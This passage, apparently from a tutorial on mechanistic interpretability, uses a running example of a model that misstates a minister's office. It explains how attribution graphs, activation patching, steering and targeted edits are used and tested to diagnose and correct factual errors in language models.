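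The gradient estimate is wrong because it assumes that the score changes in a straight line between the two values, which can hide important components. If 99% of a head's attention is on "Norland", a tiny change barely shifts that attention and the gradient is close to zero, although a full patch could redirect the attention completely. Investigators should therefore use gradients to make a shortlist, then confirm it with real patches and also patch a sample of the components that ranked low.

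Arora and colleagues compared two ways to improve the estimate. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between the two values, which took ten backward passes in their version. RelP takes one backward pass and holds some of the non-linear steps, including the attention patterns, fixed at their values on the prompt, so that the remaining computation is closer to linear. RelP identified smaller and more accurate circuits in almost all of their comparisons.

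### Attribution graphs

Patching can identify an MLP layer that matters, but not what the layer contributes. Lindsey and colleagues built their attribution graphs from features to show what each layer contributes. The features come from a transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce what the MLP layers do while keeping most features inactive at any moment. Their transcoder had 30 million features, each of which reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to all later layers.

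They make a graph for one prompt in several steps:

1. They run the model and replace its MLP layers with the transcoder's features.
2. They add error nodes, which contain the difference between the transcoder's output and the original model's. With these included, the replacement gives the same output as the model on this prompt, but nobody can interpret what an error node represents.
3. They copy the attention patterns from the original run and hold them fixed.
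4. They calculate how strongly each active feature influences later features and the output.
5. They remove the nodes and connections that contribute little, and group features with related meanings by hand.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the resulting graph links "Dallas" to features for Texas. The Texas features and the features for "capital" then link to features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

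A graph of the Keller prompt might contain one branch from "Norland" through features for heads of government to "prime", and another from "Keller" through features for finance posts to "finance". This would be much more informative than a list of heads and layers, but each step in making the graph can hide part of the explanation.

If much of the influence on "prime" comes from error nodes, the readable part of the graph may show only a minor part of the cause. The graph also treats attention patterns as fixed, so if "Norland" draws attention away from Keller's name, the graph will show a weak branch from "Keller" but not why it is weak. The investigator would have to patch the attention patterns to find out. Pruning can also remove many small contributions that together produce the answer. Forty paths contributing 0.05 each would account for the whole gap of 2.0, but a graph that drops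 weak connections might show none of them. This is a real possibility for facts, which Shone and Dunlap found to travel by several paths.

For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses to test in the original model.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, used a transcoder to study how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and compared the results with an earlier explanation. Earlier research had found individual neurons that promote years after the starting year, suppress years before it, and adjust as the starting year changes.

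The transcoder's features were relevant to the task, but they worked differently. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, whatever the starting year was, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14. The comparison between years may therefore be spread over many narrow features. The difference probably also arose partly because Goodfire chose the features from a graph of the 1711 prompt alone, while the earlier research had combined many prompts. Someone tracing the Keller error should likewise make graphs for several ministers and countries before concluding that a feature has a general role.

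### Heads, features or neurons

The size of the unit affects what an explanation can look like. Whole heads and MLP layers are few enough to patch one by one, but each has many functions, so finding that layer 14 matters gives a location more than an explanation. Learned features are easier to name, but they require training a transcoder or sparse autoencoder for the particular model, and they only approximate what the model does. Neurons are already part of the model and leave no error nodes, but researchers long considered them too hard to interpret.

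An example of the difficulty appeared in 2023 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A popular explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading them across shared neurons. Researchers designed sparse autoencoders and transcoders to separate these concepts.

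#### How small neuron circuits are

Arora and colleagues tested whether this detour is necessary. They used Llama 3.1 8B and sentences in which the verb has to agree with the subject, such as "The parents are". For each type of unit, they ranked the units by attribution, kept the highest-ranking ones as the circuit, and checked the circuit in two ways:

- *Faithfulness* is the share of the logit difference that remains when every unit outside the circuit takes its average value. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1.
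- *Completeness*, despite its name, should be 0. It is the share that remains when the units inside the circuit take their average values and the rest of the model works normally.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures in a model with more than 450,000 neurons at each token position. This circuit was about as small as those found with sparse autoencoder features.

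Earlier comparisons favoured features over neurons partly because researchers measured the MLP layer's output, which already mixes the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and using RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and features.

The same method also reproduced the Dallas example in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. It selected 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues picked 23 of them with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into six groups that match the groups of features in Claude. The match is less impressive because the 23 were picked by hand. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

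These results show that a neuron circuit can be as small as a feature circuit, but this may not hold for facts about obscure ministers, because circuit size was measured on verb agreement, a much simpler task. RelP also holds the attention patterns fixed, so switching from features to neurons doesn't remove that limitation.

#### Goodfire's case for neurons

Cammarata makes a stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and that most neurons have an understandable role. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the essay calls each direction a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

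On this view, a neuron that seems to have unrelated functions often started with one and gained related ones. Cammarata's example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one function and how many weak activations are included.

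The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues provides more systematic evidence. They used AI agents to write a short description of what each neuron does, and another model predicted from the description whether the neuron would respond to a passage. Its predictions were right 95% of the time, but the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject. A description such as "heads of government" could pass this test without showing whether the neuron distinguishes a prime minister from a finance minister.

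Another test examined whether a model could simulate a neuron's activity from its description. After a neuron was switched off, substituting the simulated activity repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This is better evidence that the descriptions capture what the neurons do, although it covers only strong activations.

Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

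#### What remains disputed

The main dispute is about how many neurons matter at once. Tigges and colleagues found that a Qwen model could lose the weakest 92% of its neuron activations with little damage, but that figure came from a single mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP networks, called experts, for each token. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and removed none from another expert that is always active.

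*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applies the same test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. With the same limit on damage, the largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons for each token, compared with 37.9% for the smallest. Larger models therefore need a smaller share of their neurons, but they have so many more that the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

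The number of neurons matters more than the share to someone who has to read a circuit. But this test measures what a model needs to predict text in general. Tracing "prime" against "finance" may involve far fewer neurons, and the results of Arora and colleagues suggest that this is possible, at least for simple behaviours.

It is also unclear how far the findings apply to the leading commercial models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders can't check this for models whose architectures are not public, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

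For the Keller error, a reasonable approach is to find the important layers and heads by patching, then examine the neurons in those layers, along with features if someone has already trained them for the model. If the neurons and features suggest different explanations, the investigator should test both on the original model.

### How often localisation explains a failure

Papers on circuits mostly show successful examples. Lindsey and colleagues reported a success rate of about a quarter for their graphs, but they judged success themselves and chose which prompts to study. Even the successful graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism.

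Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, examined failures on standard benchmarks instead. They used small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters for most tasks and 4 billion for tasks where the model acts as an agent. The agent prompts averaged more than 12,000 tokens, far too long for most graph methods.

For each failure, the researchers looked for the earliest wrong token and a replacement that would get the model to continue correctly. Four language models proposed which token was wrong, and people checked the proposals that at least two models made. The researchers then analysed the logit difference between the wrong token and the replacement, the same kind of score as "prime" minus "finance". They kept only cases with a difference above 1, so the Keller error, at +1.2, would just qualify.

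Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the score and divides it among the input tokens and internal vectors. It resembles the gradient estimate but uses special rules for the non-linear parts of the model. It also needs no reference run, because the contrast is between two possible answers to one prompt. They first made a heat map of the input tokens that favoured each answer. If this was not informative, they examined a graph of how the influence moved through the layers. Each case went into one of three categories:

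- The heat map showed the cause.
- The heat map gave no clue, but the graph showed the cause.
- Neither showed the cause.

On three of the four benchmarks, the heat map alone was enough in most cases. On the mathematics benchmark, a substantial fraction stayed unexplained even with the graph. The number of cases in their checks of agreement between annotators allows a rough estimate of these shares, if every case without an assigned cause counts as unexplained:

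| Benchmark | Task | Failures collected | Suitable for analysis | Suitable cases left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 14% or less (up to 3 of 21) |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | 300 | 17.0% | less than half |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | about 69% (11 of 16) |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | about 29% (10 of 34) |

The samples are small, and the figures for IFEval and MATH come from an early round in which the annotators chose the same category for only 71% of IFEval, 50% of MATH and 47% of EvalPlus cases. After they discussed the definitions, agreement rose to 88% on a further set of EvalPlus cases. Choosing a category evidently takes judgement, much like deciding whether a graph is "satisfying" in the work of Lindsey and colleagues.

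On IFEval and GAIA2, about two thirds of all failures were unsuitable for the method because no single replacement token would have led the model to a correct answer. On EvalPlus, many were also unsuitable because the researchers couldn't identify the first wrong token. Multiplying the suitability column by the last one suggests that the method explained at most about a fifth of all the failures collected on any benchmark. The Keller error is unusually easy to analyze this way because replacing "prime" with "finance" corrects the statement.

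#### What the explanations looked like

Tan and colleagues found that the models most often failed because they put too little weight on relevant tokens. For example, given a prompt for a travel plan in the style of Shakespeare without any commas, the smallest model wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The heat map showed that the word "commas" did not count against the comma in this model, though it clearly did in the 4-billion-parameter model. Other failures came from too much weight on irrelevant tokens, or from both problems together.

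In one case that needed the graph, a model had just repeated a request, as instructed. It should next have written "<<" to open the answer, but it wrote "First", the next word of the prompt. The heat map showed strong influences in both directions. In the graph, support for "<<" rose sharply at layer 16 and overtook support for "First". Later layers added more support for "First", which ended 5.25 logits ahead. The logit lens might show a similar late reversal in the Keller case.

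One unexplained case was an arithmetic error. In calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20, the model wrote "about 1.4" and then added the digit 0 instead of 1. The graph tracked whole vectors at each position, and Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining such an error would require following the calculation through individual neurons.

To check the heat maps, they masked the most influential tokens in 60 cases. Masking 1.7 tokens on average changed the model's first choice in every case. When they ranked the tokens by an ordinary gradient instead, it took 3.7 tokens on average, and in a few cases the first choice didn't change. The heat maps therefore identify tokens that matter. But the test only checked whether the model stopped choosing the wrong token, not whether it chose the right one. Masking "Norland" would count as a success even if the model then answered "foreign minister".

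Tan and colleagues also ran larger models on the IFEval failures. The instruction, the rest of the request and the text written so far all counted against the wrong token when the larger model corrected the error. When it didn't, the pattern hardly changed. They take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the method divides the logit difference into contributions, and some of these have to become more negative when a model comes to prefer the right token. It is still informative that the instruction's contribution was one of them.

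#### Does looking inside improve predictions?

An explanation should also help predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* tested this with AI agents that predicted the effects of prompt edits. Agents with tools for reading a model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

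The tools in that test read activations, so the result doesn't apply directly to patching, which changes them, but it does set a useful standard for the Keller case. The prompt tests are enough to predict that "Norland" will lead to "prime" for another finance minister. If the head in layer 22 explains the error, knowing about it should allow predictions that the prompt tests alone do not, such as which ministers' names will be strong enough to overcome the effect of the country.

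## Testing the explanation by intervention

Patching one head in layer 22 lowered the Keller score from +1.2 to −0.3 and changed the answer from "prime minister" to "finance minister". To conclude that this head causes the error, an investigator needs five premises:

1. Changing the head's output changes the answer.
2. The answer changed because the model lost what the head normally contributes, and not because the intervention damaged the model.
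3. Other components didn't react in a way that hid or exaggerated the head's contribution.
4. The head contributes to this error in particular, rather than to every answer about political offices.
5. All of this also holds for other prompts that produce the error.

The patch supports only the first premise. At a score of +1.2, "prime" leads "finance" by so little that many disturbances could reverse their order. To support the other premises, the investigator can test the head for four properties:

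| Property | Meaning | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The error doesn't occur without the head's contribution | Suppress the head in prompts that produce the error | The model may need the head for right answers too |
| Sufficiency | The head's contribution is enough to produce the error | Copy the head's output from an error run into a reference run | Other components may also be able to produce the error alone |
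| Specificity | The head affects the error and little else | Suppress the head in prompts that the model answers correctly | The test may have left out the prompts that need the head most |
| Prediction on unseen prompts | The head's activity forecasts new errors | Use the activity to predict the answers to new prompts | The activity may accompany the cause without being part of it |

Negative results need care too, because two heads that can each cause the error alone will both look unnecessary when tested one at a time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false findings in this field, shows that such redundancy also makes the results of a common circuit test misleading. In its example, the input is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1.

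The test keeps a circuit's components and switches off all the others. In this network, A alone passes, B alone passes, and so do A and B together. A and B are equally small, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which explanation is right. The experimenter can settle it by setting a component to a value that the input wouldn't give it. When the input is 0 and the experimenter sets A to 1, the output is 1. If the circuit were B alone, the output would be 0. Setting B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, so the circuit must contain both.

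For the Keller error, the investigator can also test the explanation by copying one head's Norland output into the Europe run. They still have to know which components to try, and in a large model a second pathway may be active only in some contexts.

### Components that compensate

Real language models also have overlapping pathways. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer during factual recall caused another to compensate by increasing its effect.

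*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures compensation by comparing how much a head adds directly to the right answer's logit with how much that logit drops when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 directly but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, other components have made up the remaining 0.3, and an investigator who looked only at the drop would underestimate the head's direct contribution by more than half. If the drop is larger than 0.5, later components contributed less to the logit without the head, and the drop overestimates the head's direct contribution.

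Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that backup components are already active in the intact model, where they oppose the component that the researcher later removes. On this account, removing that component ends their opposition, and this change looks as if they had switched on to compensate.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' signal in steps, from its normal value to its value for the opposite verdict and beyond, and measured how 81 later neurons and directions responded.

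Of the 81 contributions, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those rose as the signal fell. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between. This is good evidence that, in this task, parts of the model constantly oppose the signal, whereas spare parts would do nothing until it fell below some level and then switch on. But the researchers chose these 81 contributions because they promoted or suppressed words for "true" and "false", so opposition may be less common elsewhere. The result also may not apply to recalling someone's office, which is a different task from judging a statement.

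If some errors remain when the investigator suppresses the Keller head, the next step is to reduce the head's contribution gradually and record which other components change. The investigator can then suppress those components along with the head. If the remaining errors disappear, the model had more than one way to produce them.

*The Hydra Effect* raises the question of which component is responsible for an output: the one that affects it in the intact model, or the ones that compensate when that component is removed. An error the model has already made is explained by the component that contributed in that run, but preventing the error may also require dealing with the components that compensate.

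### Choosing a realistic replacement

Suppressing a head means replacing its output with something else, usually zero, its average over many prompts, or its value in a matched prompt. The choice can change the result. Ahmad and colleagues put all these options on one scale:

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $v$ is the replacement value and $m$ is the midpoint between the values in the two matched prompts. $\Delta$ is the value in the reference prompt minus the value in the error prompt. Keeping the error prompt's value gives $\lambda = +1$, and copying the reference value gives $\lambda = -1$.

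Suppose one number in the head's output is 6 in the Norland run and 4 in the Europe run, so $m$ is 5 and $\Delta$ is −2. Replacing the number with zero gives $\lambda = -5$ and changes it three times as much as copying the Europe value would. If its average over all prompts is 9, replacing it with that average gives $\lambda = +4$, which strengthens the signal the investigator wanted to remove.

The model may never produce such values in this context, so their effect on later layers may have little to do with the error. A value from a matched prompt or an average over prompts of the same kind is safer.

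### Fix rates and break rates

Suppose the investigator collects 40 prompts about finance ministers that the model wrongly completes with "prime minister", and 200 prompts about real prime ministers that it completes correctly. The investigator used none of these prompts to find the head. For each prompt, the investigator replaces the head's output with its average output over prompts that name Europe instead of a country.

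Suppressing the head corrects 30 of the 40 errors, a fix rate of 75%, and makes 12 of the 200 right answers wrong, a break rate of 6%. An answer counts as corrected only if the model now gives the right office. Suppressing heads chosen at random from nearby layers corrects 2 of the 40 errors on average. Since suppressing most heads has so little effect, general damage is unlikely to explain the 30 corrections. The head therefore contributes to most of these errors.

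Whether suppressing it improves the model depends on how common the error is. Suppose that 5% of prompts trigger the error and the model answers all the others correctly:

| | Per 1,000 prompts | Effect of suppressing the head |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 75% fixed: about 38 |
| Right answers | 950 | 6% spoiled: 57 |

Suppressing the head raises the number of wrong answers from 50 to about 70, even though the head is implicated in the error.

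With a fix rate $f$ and a break rate $b$, an intervention reduces the number of wrong answers only if the share of prompts that trigger the error is greater than

$$\frac{b}{f + b} = \frac{0.06}{0.75 + 0.06} \approx 7.4\%$$

The calculated result is uncertain. Twelve breaks in 200 are compatible with a true break rate of about 3.5% to 10%, which would mean 33 to 97 spoiled answers per 1,000 prompts. At the bottom of that range, suppressing the head would help slightly. The calculation also depends on the other 950 prompts resembling the ones about prime ministers. Prompts about prime ministers are a good test of specificity because they are the most likely to need a head that promotes "prime", but the break rate could be close to zero for questions about rivers or novelists. To estimate the overall effect, the investigator needs a sample of real user prompts.

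The spoiled answers also suggest that the head normally helps the model answer "prime minister" for people who led governments, and that the error arises when it does the same for someone who did not.

Testing whether the head's attention predicts errors on unseen prompts requires another experiment. Before reading any answers, the investigator could measure how strongly the head attends to the names of 30 new ministers and predict an error wherever the attention is low. If these predictions are no more accurate than predicting the answer "prime minister" every time, measuring the head's attention adds little to what the prompt tests had already shown.

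### Reading a property and controlling it

A property can be easy to read from a model's activity and still hard to control, as in Vicentino's replication on Qwen3.6-27B.

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, compared reading and control in a realistic setting. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry out 300 tasks on live websites. At each step the prompt listed the available actions, and any action not on the list counted as a hallucination. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, the model tried to type into a search box that wasn't available. Of the model's 2,071 actions, 32.6% were hallucinations. These are faithfulness errors rather than factual ones, but the study tests the same methods.

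The researchers trained linear probes to predict hallucinations from the residual stream, keeping all actions from the same task together in either the training or the test data. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.80 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The signal was much stronger later, at the start of the field that identifies a page element and at the start of the identifier itself.

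They then steered the model along the probes' directions and also tried changing heads and MLP layers directly:

| Intervention | Hallucinations fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at the start of the field, layer 17 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| The same steering with a reformatted action list | 58.1% | 7.0% |
| Steering at the start of the identifier, layer 18 | 46.3% | 10.1% |
| Steering at the end of the prompt, layer 18 | 41.5% | 10.8% |
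| Tripling the output of all heads in layer 22 and halving MLP layers 22–24 | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| Tripling the output of the ten heads with the largest measured effects and halving three MLP layers | 4.4% | 3.5% |

Probes were accurate at the start of the identifier, but steering there fixed fewer than half of the hallucinations. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of where steering will work.

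Because hallucinations were so common in this setting, the best steering would reduce them substantially, fixing about 278 of every 1,000 actions and breaking about 47. It would break more actions than it fixed if the model hallucinated on fewer than about 7.6% of actions. An action counts as fixed if it is on the list, even if it does nothing to complete the task.

The reformatted list gave the same options as a numbered list instead of JSON, a common data format. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the probe had learned a direction that mixes hallucination with the format of the prompt. The drop of 27 points is unlikely to be chance, but its true size is uncertain because the samples were small. The percentages fit about 41 hallucinated actions in the original format and 31 in the new one. Steering still fixed more than half of the hallucinations in the new format, so at least part of the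 direction carried over.

### When an error has no clear location

The same study tests two assumptions behind the search for the Keller head: that a few components are responsible for an error, and that matched pairs of prompts exist.

To test the first assumption, Aghzal and colleagues started from cases where the model produced a valid action and disturbed one component at a time, either multiplying an MLP layer's output by ten or adding noise to an attention head. Some of these changes produced invalid actions, but they didn't resemble the model's usual hallucinations. Those were plausible, such as "Search make, model, or keyword", while increasing the output of layer 15 produced strings such as "VA R-" followed by a long row of digits. Disturbing a component can therefore cause errors even if that component didn't cause the error under study. In a test of sufficiency, the intervention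 has to reproduce the same wrong answer, so in the Keller example the model must answer "prime minister", not just anything other than "finance minister".

They also tried dozens of combinations of heads and MLP layers, but none fixed more than 8.9% of the hallucinations. They take this as evidence that the computation is spread across many components. That is plausible, although these experiments multiplied whole heads and layers by fixed factors, and a more precise intervention might have done better. The success of steering is consistent with their conclusion, because the residual stream at one point combines the outputs of many components, so a change there can control an error that no small group of heads produces.

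The relevant part of the prompt was also hard to identify. In cases where the model wrote "Search", adding noise to the list of actions lowered the probability of that word to 0.33, compared with about 0.67 when the researchers added noise to the task description. The list clearly matters, but this doesn't show which feature of it leads to "Search". In about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same identifier earlier in the task and could copy it from there, so corrupting the list often left the action unchanged.

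To test the second assumption, the researchers tried to build matched pairs by removing the chosen valid action from the list and running the model again. This produced a hallucination only 38% of the time. By the next step, the original and altered runs had the same action in only 28% of pairs, and they were often on different pages. The cases that did produce a hallucination could still serve as pairs for the first step, but findings from them might not apply to the other cases.

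The Keller error should be easier to study because it comes down to a single word and the prompts differ only in a place name. The investigator can still check both assumptions:

- Repeat the search separately on each error prompt and count how often the same head ranks first. If a different head comes first each time, an average over all the prompts would hide this.
- Report how many errors disappear when "Europe" replaces the country. The errors that don't disappear have no matched pair, so the search can't explain them.

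### How fragile steering is

The effect of steering can depend on its strength as well as on format. In the web-agent study, increasing the strength from 40 to 60 cut the share of hallucinations fixed from 85.4% to 48.8% and raised the share of valid actions broken from 7.0% to 30.2%. At a strength of 80, steering fixed no hallucinations and broke almost every valid action.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found similar problems when they steered Llama 3.1 8B with features from public sparse autoencoders. Some features worked as expected. Strengthening one for coffee changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. A feature for tennis changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for coffee and health produced coffee at 5 and hot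 tea at 6, and the grammar began to break down at 8. At every strength, a feature for pigeons made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird.

The feature labels were also unreliable. Three features in different layers were labeled "references to coffee" but behaved differently. The one in layer 29 responded to the letters "coff", and suppressing it led the model to write "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, labeled as being about exposure to hazards, also affected the word "exposure" in a sentence about photography.

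Ronge and colleagues present examples but don't estimate how common such failures are. They also used a single random seed, so the change from baseball to soccer may partly be due to chance. Even if it isn't, steering at a strength of 1 may have raised the logit for "tennis" without making it the most likely word. The "coffin" result is more convincing because the feature's activity and the effect of steering both suggest that the feature represents the letters rather than the drink.

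They recommend systematically testing how a feature affects the model's output, much as drug trials measure effects on patients, instead of relying on the feature's label. An investigator who steers the model away from the Keller error should try several steering strengths, neighbouring layers and new sentence templates, and report the fix and break rates for each. Steering with random directions of the same length shows how much of the effect any disturbance of that size would produce.

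### Explanations for networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyses language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. If a method finds a convincing explanation in such a model, the same finding in a trained model is weak evidence. The idea follows a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond because the standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

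The paper recommends running the whole analysis on $B$ random copies of the network and calculating

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained model}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even this few can give a statistically significant result.

The experiments used linear probes and 100 random copies. On BERT, an older language model, probes for whether film reviews were positive or negative did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech did better than on the copies only in the middle layers. On Pythia-160M, a probe could partly predict places' locations from the input vectors alone, with an $R^2$ of about 0.45, and still reached 0.38 after the vectors had passed through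 random layers. By the last layers, the trained model was clearly better than the random copies.

Random networks do so well because they still receive the words and pass on a scrambled version of them. A probe can learn that "awful" usually appears in negative reviews even if the network contributes nothing. The trained layers may still contain the information, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show that training put it there. A probe that reads "finance minister" from the vector at "Keller" should also be compared with probes on random networks. Beating random copies is only a minimum standard, and the paper suggests other comparisons, such as with partly trained versions of the model and with shuffled labels.

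Random copies are less useful for testing the Keller head, because a model with random weights wouldn't answer "prime minister". The greater danger there is that the investigator selects a head that corrected many errors by luck. Suppose none of a model's 1,024 heads is connected to the error, but suppressing any one of them has a 5% chance of correcting each answer. If their effects are independent, the best head will probably correct 7 or 8 of 40 errors. Thirty corrections would be far more than that, even if the investigator had chosen the head using the same 40 prompts.

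### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, divide causal claims into three levels and argue that evidence at one level can't support a claim at a higher one:

| Level | Example for the Keller error | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The head pays more attention to "Norland" when the model answers "prime minister" | Recorded activity or a linear probe |
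| Intervention | Suppressing the head makes the error less frequent across a set of prompts | Patching, suppression or steering |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, the model would have answered "finance minister" without the head's contribution | A changed run of the same prompt, with a clear rule about what stays fixed |

Steering belongs to the intervention level. A direction that reliably changes whether the model answers "prime minister" can be used to control the answer, but it may combine several concepts or work by a route that the model doesn't normally use. To claim that the model represents the office with this direction, the investigator would also need evidence that the direction works in other contexts and has few side effects.

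Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as very hard to verify. For a single prompt, though, language models are easier to study than patients, because an investigator can repeat the same run with only one head changed. The investigator must still decide what "without the head's contribution" means, since replacing the head's output with zero, an average or a matched value can give different results. It also matters whether later components are allowed to respond to the change.

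A pilot study of 50 interpretability papers found that 53.5% of 185 claims used stronger causal language than the method supported. The exact figure isn't reliable, because an AI model made the main classifications with some human checks, and when seven models repeated the task from fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The classification rules also didn't account for hedges such as "may". The results depend heavily on how words are interpreted. For example, the study's rules classify "encodes" as counterfactual, but the paper's checklist for researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. The study is better evidence that researchers use causal words inconsistently than that half of their claims are wrong.

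Researchers using the checklist should state what they measured, what level of evidence their method provides, and what level their claim requires. If the claim requires a higher level than the method provides, they should weaken the claim or run a stronger experiment. They should also list the alternative explanations they haven't ruled out, the conditions they varied, and the models and tasks the claim covers.

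The investigator could report that, in one model, replacing the Keller head's output with an average from "Europe" prompts corrected 30 of 40 false answers about finance ministers but made 12 of 200 right answers about prime ministers wrong. Calling the head "the mechanism" would overstate this result, because ten errors remained and another pathway may be responsible for them. Saying that the head "stores" the false fact would overstate it even more, because no test has shown that the model has stored a false fact about Keller.

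## Correcting the error by a targeted edit

Suppressing the head in layer 22 corrected most of the false answers about finance ministers, but it also made so many correct answers wrong that the model could become less accurate overall. A better repair depends on why the model made the error. If it never learned Keller's post, the repair has to supply the fact, though teaching the model to decline would at least remove the false statement. If it learned the post but still answers "prime", the repair has to strengthen the recall of "finance" or weaken the effect of "Norland".

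| Correction | What it changes | Which diagnosis it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Steering or rescaling components | Internal values while the model runs | Failed extraction or a failed knowledge check |
| Restoring the recall process | Weights, through training aimed at the steps of recall | Failed extraction, including overshadowing |
| Model editing | A few weights | A missing or false fact about one subject |
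| Ordinary fine-tuning | Many weights | Many missing facts, or a habit of answering instead of declining |
| Supplying the fact | The prompt | A missing fact, or one that changes often |

Steering does not change the model's weights, so it is easy to undo. According to Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, its main weaknesses are that it needs a good direction and that its effect may not carry over to new prompts. Model editing can update a single fact without retraining the model, but Naseem notes that it mostly applies to facts and can have side effects.

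Supplying the fact in the prompt is often the only option for someone who can't change the model. The user can write it there, or a retrieval system can find a relevant passage in a collection of documents and add it. This works well for facts such as who currently holds an office, which would otherwise need a new edit whenever the holder changed. It may also overcome a failed extraction, though the model may still answer "prime minister" when the prompt states Keller's real post.

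### Restoring the recall process

Yu and colleagues turned their account of enrichment and extraction failures into a training method called Mechanistic Hallucination Mitigation (MHM). It needs a question, the right answer $y$ and the model's wrong answer $y'$. During training, it applies the logit lens to the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers in chosen parts of the model, and adds this term to the usual fine-tuning loss:

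$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MHM}} = -\sum_{\ell \in L_m} \log p_m^{(\ell)}(y) \;-\; \sum_{\ell \in L_a} \log \frac{p_a^{(\ell)}(y)}{p_a^{(\ell)}(y')}$$

Here $p_m^{(\ell)}$ and $p_a^{(\ell)}$ are the probabilities that the logit lens computes from the MLP and attention outputs at layer $\ell$. For Keller, $y$ is "finance" and $y'$ is "prime". The MLP sum trains the model to retrieve "finance" more strongly, and the attention sum trains it to pass on "finance" rather than "prime".

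They trained three models on questions that each had answered wrongly, then tested them on paraphrases of those questions and on questions they had originally answered correctly. These are the results for Llama-2:

| Method | Natural Questions: errors fixed | Natural Questions: right answers kept | TruthfulQA: errors fixed | TruthfulQA: right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 47.6% | 95.5% | 48.2% | 95.6% |
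| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.8% | 82.3% | 44.1% | 96.5% |
| MEND, a network that predicts weight changes | 39.8% | 86.9% | 33.7% | 40.5% |
| DoLa, which contrasts early and late layers | 27.0% | 69.6% | 43.4% | 81.0% |
| Five example questions in the prompt | 27.5% | 91.7% | 36.8% | 97.9% |

On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, MHM has a fix rate of 47.6% and a break rate of 4.5%, so it reduces the number of wrong answers if the model originally gets more than about 9% of such questions wrong. For ordinary fine-tuning, the threshold is about 30%. MHM also fixed the most errors on this dataset in Pythia and GPT-J. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, DoLa fixed slightly more errors than MHM in Pythia.

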